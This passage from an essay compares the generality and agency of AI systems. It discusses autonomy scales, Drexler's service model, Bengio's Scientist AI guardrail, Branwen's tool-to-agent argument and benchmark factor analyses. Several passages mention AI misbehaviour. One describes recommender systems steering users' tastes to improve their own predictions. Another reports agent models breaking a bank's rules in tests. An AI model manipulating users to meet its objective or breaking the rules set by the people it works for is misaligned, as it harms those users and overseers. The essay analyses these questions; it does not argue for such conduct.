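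The autonomy scale isn't entirely separate from breadth either. A system at level 1 can do a single automated task, at level 2 a range of them, and at level 3 the majority of tasks independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted these levels from a standard scale for automated driving, where the job is always the same. AlphaGo only plays Go, so it would be at level 1 if "tasks" meant tasks in general. They put it at level 3, presumably because they were thinking of the tasks involved in playing Go, and on that reading a narrow system can be highly autonomous. If "tasks" did mean tasks in general, a narrow system couldn't score high, and part of the apparent connection between breadth and agency would come from the wording of the scale.

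Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical. AlphaGo scores 1 because it has a limited effect on a simulated game. A system with a limited effect on a physical environment scores 3, so giving AlphaGo a robot arm to place its own stones might raise its score to 3, even though it would play the same moves for the same reasons. A regulator can use the score to help judge what a system could damage, but can learn little from it about how the system pursues its goals.

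### Narrow systems that act alone

Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency. But on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, such a robot would score 3 for efficacy, the same as Sonnet and higher than ChatGPT-3.5, because it affects a physical environment, though only to a limited extent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo, which also has only one job, at 4 on every scale except generality.

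Factory robots and self-driving cars are both narrow, so breadth can't explain why the robots count as having no agency and the cars as having a lot. Chan and colleagues base their judgment of factory robots on the robots' confinement to the factory. A self-driving car, by contrast, operates among people who never agreed to deal with it and who are affected by its mistakes.

The welding robot and the self-driving car also differ in how much they decide for themselves. Engineers have usually worked out the robot's movements in advance, while a passenger gives the car only a destination, and the car chooses the route, the speed and when to change lanes. Chan and colleagues' list of characteristics captures this difference better than their remark about factories does. By that list, the car seems fairly agentic, because its goal is underspecified, it carries out its own decisions, and it may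 move into the left lane now to prepare for a later left turn.

It seems much more natural to judge a machine's agency by how much it works out for itself than by how far its effects spread. A warehouse robot receives a list of orders, plans its own route between the shelves and finds another way when someone blocks an aisle, but it never leaves the building. An automatic floodgate affects every farm downstream, but all it does is open when the river reaches a fixed height. The robot is more agentic by the first measure, even though the floodgate's effects spread further. Confinement is a good reason to worry less about a machine, which may be why it appears in a paper about harms, but a confined machine can still be agentic.

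A system can be agentic without being general, at least if "general" refers to the range of jobs it can do. A self-driving car, for example, only drives. But it has to cope with rain, roadworks, cyclists and badly parked vans, and if each of these counts as a separate environment, the car succeeds in many environments and isn't so narrow. A car that could follow only one fixed loop would have to cope with less variety, and would also seem less agentic.

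Some breadth within the job may therefore be necessary for acting alone in a place that nobody controls. Waymo's cars can ask people for help in unusual situations, and a car has less need to ask as it learns to handle more kinds of situations. Factory owners instead keep the surroundings so predictable that the robot doesn't need to cope with much, so long unattended operation is weak evidence of agency when engineers have removed the surprises.

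### General systems meant not to act

Two well-known proposals aim for the reverse combination, a very broad system with little or no agency. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, in which developers produce many services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and then stop. One of these services would develop new services. The collection as a whole could eventually do almost any task, but no single system would pursue a goal across all of them.

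The collection resembles the router with fifty game programs, except that it could build a program for a fifty-first game. It would therefore pass a test on held-out environments if the test allowed time for development. The collection would be broad, but people would still decide which tasks it did. Drexler allows that some services could act as agents for a limited task.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a single system called "Scientist AI". It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked how likely a bridge is to fail under a certain load, the system would give an estimate without trying to keep the bridge standing. They also want to use it as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability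 that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would not go ahead if the estimate was too high.

Both works are proposals, so at most they show that such systems are conceivable. ChatGPT-3.5 is a real but modest example. It answered questions on a very wide range of subjects but couldn't do anything online without a person's help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still gave it 2 for autonomy and 2 for efficacy, because it produced its answers independently and those answers influenced what people did. If they are right, a general system can have little agency but probably can't have none at all.

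A system that only makes predictions can also acquire some agency from its training. Chan and colleagues mention predictive algorithms that change users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. For example, a program rewarded for guessing which video someone will watch next could improve its record by steering that person towards more predictable tastes. It can act only through its recommendations, but it still affects the world in a way that serves its objective. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid such incentives by training their system to explain observations, not to please or imitate people.

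### From tool to agent

The usual objection to these proposals is that a few lines of code can turn a general predictor into an agent. For example, someone asks the predictor which action is most likely to lead to a booked flight. A program takes that action, gives the predictor the resulting web page and asks again. Zhu and Cai trace this method to early systems such as ReAct, which alternated between reasoning, acting and observing the result. The predictor doesn't need a goal of its own, because the question supplies one and the loop uses the predictions to pursue it.

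Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will be under constant pressure to turn tool AIs, which only inform people who then decide what to do, into agents. One of his arguments is economic, since waiting for people is slow. Suppose a job takes 200 steps, and the system needs five seconds to do each one and a person needs two minutes to approve it. The job takes about 17 minutes without approval and almost seven hours with it. A company will find it hard to keep requiring approval if its competitors don't.

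His other argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system has to choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and when to stop thinking, and all of these are actions. A system that learns to choose them well should therefore give better answers than one that doesn't, even if people only want answers from it.

Events since then support the economic argument. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Salesforce, a business software company, aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025, and that Microsoft and Anthropic gave existing products the ability to act. The argument about intelligence is harder to test, because it would require comparing an agent with a tool that developers had put as much effort into training.

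The simplest reply is that Branwen's argument is about what people will build, and doesn't show that generality and agency are the same. If anything, it assumes that they are different, since there would be no pressure to turn general tools into agents if they were agents already. Adding a loop to a model can produce a system that books flights without changing what the model knows.

Another reply is that a system with a loop added can act, but not necessarily well. Zhu and Cai note that in the original WebArena study, the best agent based on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. In the first study of OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, the best system scored below 12.2% and people scored 72.4%. GPT-4 already knew a lot about many subjects, so its failures weren't mainly due to a lack of broad knowledge. Later systems did much better, but not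 because of the loop alone. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) report in *APTBench* that developers increasingly include data about agents' behaviour even in the first stage of training. The need for such training suggests that breadth doesn't automatically bring agentic skill.

Drexler would add that people mostly want particular jobs done. A fast service that finishes one job and stops can meet much of the demand for speed without a goal that outlasts the job. This also helps answer Branwen's second argument. A question-answering system that decides which calculation to run next is pursuing a goal in a small way, but its actions can be limited to its own computation. It would be more goal-directed on Chan and colleagues' account, and perhaps do more planning, but a person would still decide whether to act on its answers.

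Such limits may not survive commercial pressure. The person who carries out the system's answers may stop checking them, and the limit would then have no practical effect. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is a partial response, because it gives the non-agentic system a use even if other people keep building agents.

### Do better all-round models make better agents?

Researchers now test language models on so many benchmarks that they can look for a connection statistically. They arrange the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for a few underlying quantities that explain most of the differences. One method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variance between models. This sum is the first component. The second captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. If a model that did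 better on one benchmark always did proportionately better on all the others, the first component would explain 100% of the variance.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this method to 77 models from 21 families, using tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

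They then used these components to predict results on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. If E is a model's error rate on such a test and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are its first three components, the prediction has the form

ln(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α,

where the βs and α are numbers fitted to the data. The logarithm keeps the predicted error rate between 0 and 1. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and report that it precisely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent.

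This 2024 result suggested that one could predict how well a model would perform as an agent without ever letting it act. But Ruan and colleagues also found that programming ability drove agent performance. A model with wide knowledge but poor programming ability would have done badly, so the result is better evidence that programming matters than that breadth does.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025, repeated the analysis with newer tests, including several that require models to act. It covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. For models run at several reasoning settings, it kept the best score. Epoch AI estimated each of the many missing scores from the five most similar cases before looking for components.

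The first component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The second was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data of the same shape, and the later ones looked like noise.

The largest weights in the second component were as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
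| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning about physics | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores highly on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its overall level. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest, which included GPT-5, all came from OpenAI.

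The result shows only that some models are relatively better at agent tasks than others of the same general level. It doesn't show that agentic ability is independent of general ability, because principal component analysis always makes the second component uncorrelated with the first. The second component also includes weakness at vision and mathematics, so it may reflect one company's priorities more than any basic division between knowing and acting.

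Analyses from 2026 still find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Earlier studies disagreed about the details. One, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variance and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The shares aren't directly comparable because each study used different models and tests.

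In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used selected short questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks to predict 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks, three of them about software. When they predicted each model's score from the other models, the average error was under 4 percentage points, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time.

Tests in which a model never acts can therefore predict agent performance quite well. But Song and colleagues chose questions for their ability to predict it, and some of their source benchmarks tested planning, debugging or tool use. Their result shows that about a hundred well-chosen questions are informative, not that models with broader abilities make better agents.

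### Why correlation doesn't make them one property

Expensive cars tend to have both powerful engines and good stereos because the same buyers pay for both, but replacing the stereo won't make the car faster. The abilities of language models could be correlated for a similar reason. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation of the general factor, in which a single underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

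Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic worked hard on agentic programming, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for this explanation, since they would need such data less if every ability improved together.

Progress over time can also create a correlation. Here are six invented models from two generations.

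| Model | Question-answering score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Old 2 | 25 | 25 |
| Old 3 | 30 | 20 |
| New 1 | 70 | 80 |
| New 2 | 75 | 75 |
| New 3 | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models, the correlation between skill at answering questions and skill as an agent is 0.95. Within each generation it is −1, so the best model at answering questions is the worst agent. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data, where the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. Some of those benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart differ on almost any task.

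The pattern also depends on which systems are tested. These studies score general-purpose language models but not self-driving cars, which would not fit the pattern.

A general factor isn't the same as generality. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities. Fifty chess engines tested on ten variants of chess would probably produce one large factor, because the stronger engines would tend to win at all ten, but every engine would still be narrow. The factor describes how systems in a group differ from one another, not how broad each system is.

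Agent benchmarks also don't measure independence, so even a perfect correlation would show only that models that answer questions well also complete agent tasks well.

### When the two rankings disagree

Comparing models of similar general ability avoids some of these problems. Qin and colleagues found six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but differed by 30 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. Models with nearly equal scores on a broad test can therefore differ greatly as agents. The result doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated, because a two-point range in MMLU scores is too narrow to test whether those scores predict performance on SWE-bench.

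Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed comparison in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*. They scored 15 recent models on seven basic abilities, such as using knowledge, reasoning and finding relevant information in a long text. They then used 1,451 records of the same models acting as customer-service agents for a bank to grade each model on seven aspects of its behavior, including planning, choosing actions, recovering from errors and knowing when to stop.

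Guo and colleagues tested how well the basic abilities predicted the overall quality of a model's actions. They left out one family of models at a time, fitted a formula to the others and applied it to the omitted family. The predictions had a Q² of 0.37, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than the average of the other models. The basic abilities therefore helped predict quality but left most of the variation unexplained.

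The table shows four of the models. The first column of figures is the plain average of the seven basic scores.

| Model | Basic abilities | Predicted quality of actions | Actual quality of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.3 | 66.5 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 68.5 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.0 | 64.2 | 69.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 49.9 |

The most revealing comparison is between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini scored higher on all seven basic abilities, but Sonnet scored higher on all seven aspects of acting that Guo and colleagues graded. Gemini was therefore the worse agent, even though it would pass any threshold we chose on at least as many basic abilities as Sonnet.

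Early mistakes that spoiled the rest of a conversation don't seem to fully explain Gemini's poor results. Guo and colleagues also restarted three models from the same points in earlier conversations, with the same history, tools and account records. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules most often, GLM-5.2 less often, and Claude Fable 5 only occasionally. Adding an instruction to check the requirements before acting didn't change the order.

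This evidence covers only one kind of work, and AI systems did much of the grading. Gemini might do relatively better in another domain or with a different harness. But one clear case is enough to show that wider basic ability doesn't guarantee better action, and this pair is a good candidate.
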